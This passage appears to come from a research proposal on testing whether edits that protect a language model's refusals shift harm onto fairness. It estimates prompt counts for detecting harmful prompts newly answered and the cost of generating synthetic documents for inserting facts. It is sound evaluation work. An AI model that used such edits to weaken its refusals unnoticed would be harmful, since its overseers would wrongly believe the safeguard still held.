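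Refusals and fairness need testing in the same models because protecting one could shift the damage to the other. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the response to the harmful request changed the output for the key $(0,1)$, which an unprotected edit would have left unchanged. If that key belonged to a question about an ethnic group, testing only refusals would miss the change, and the protection would appear to have worked.

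The experiment would need more prompts than XSTest provides. A paired test would need roughly 375 prompts to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the drop in the earlier example, where 7 percent of harmful prompts were newly answered and 2 percent newly refused. If those rates were 4 and 2 percent, it would need about 1,600. Generating the documents would be fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model, so a set for 24 facts would cost less than $2,000.
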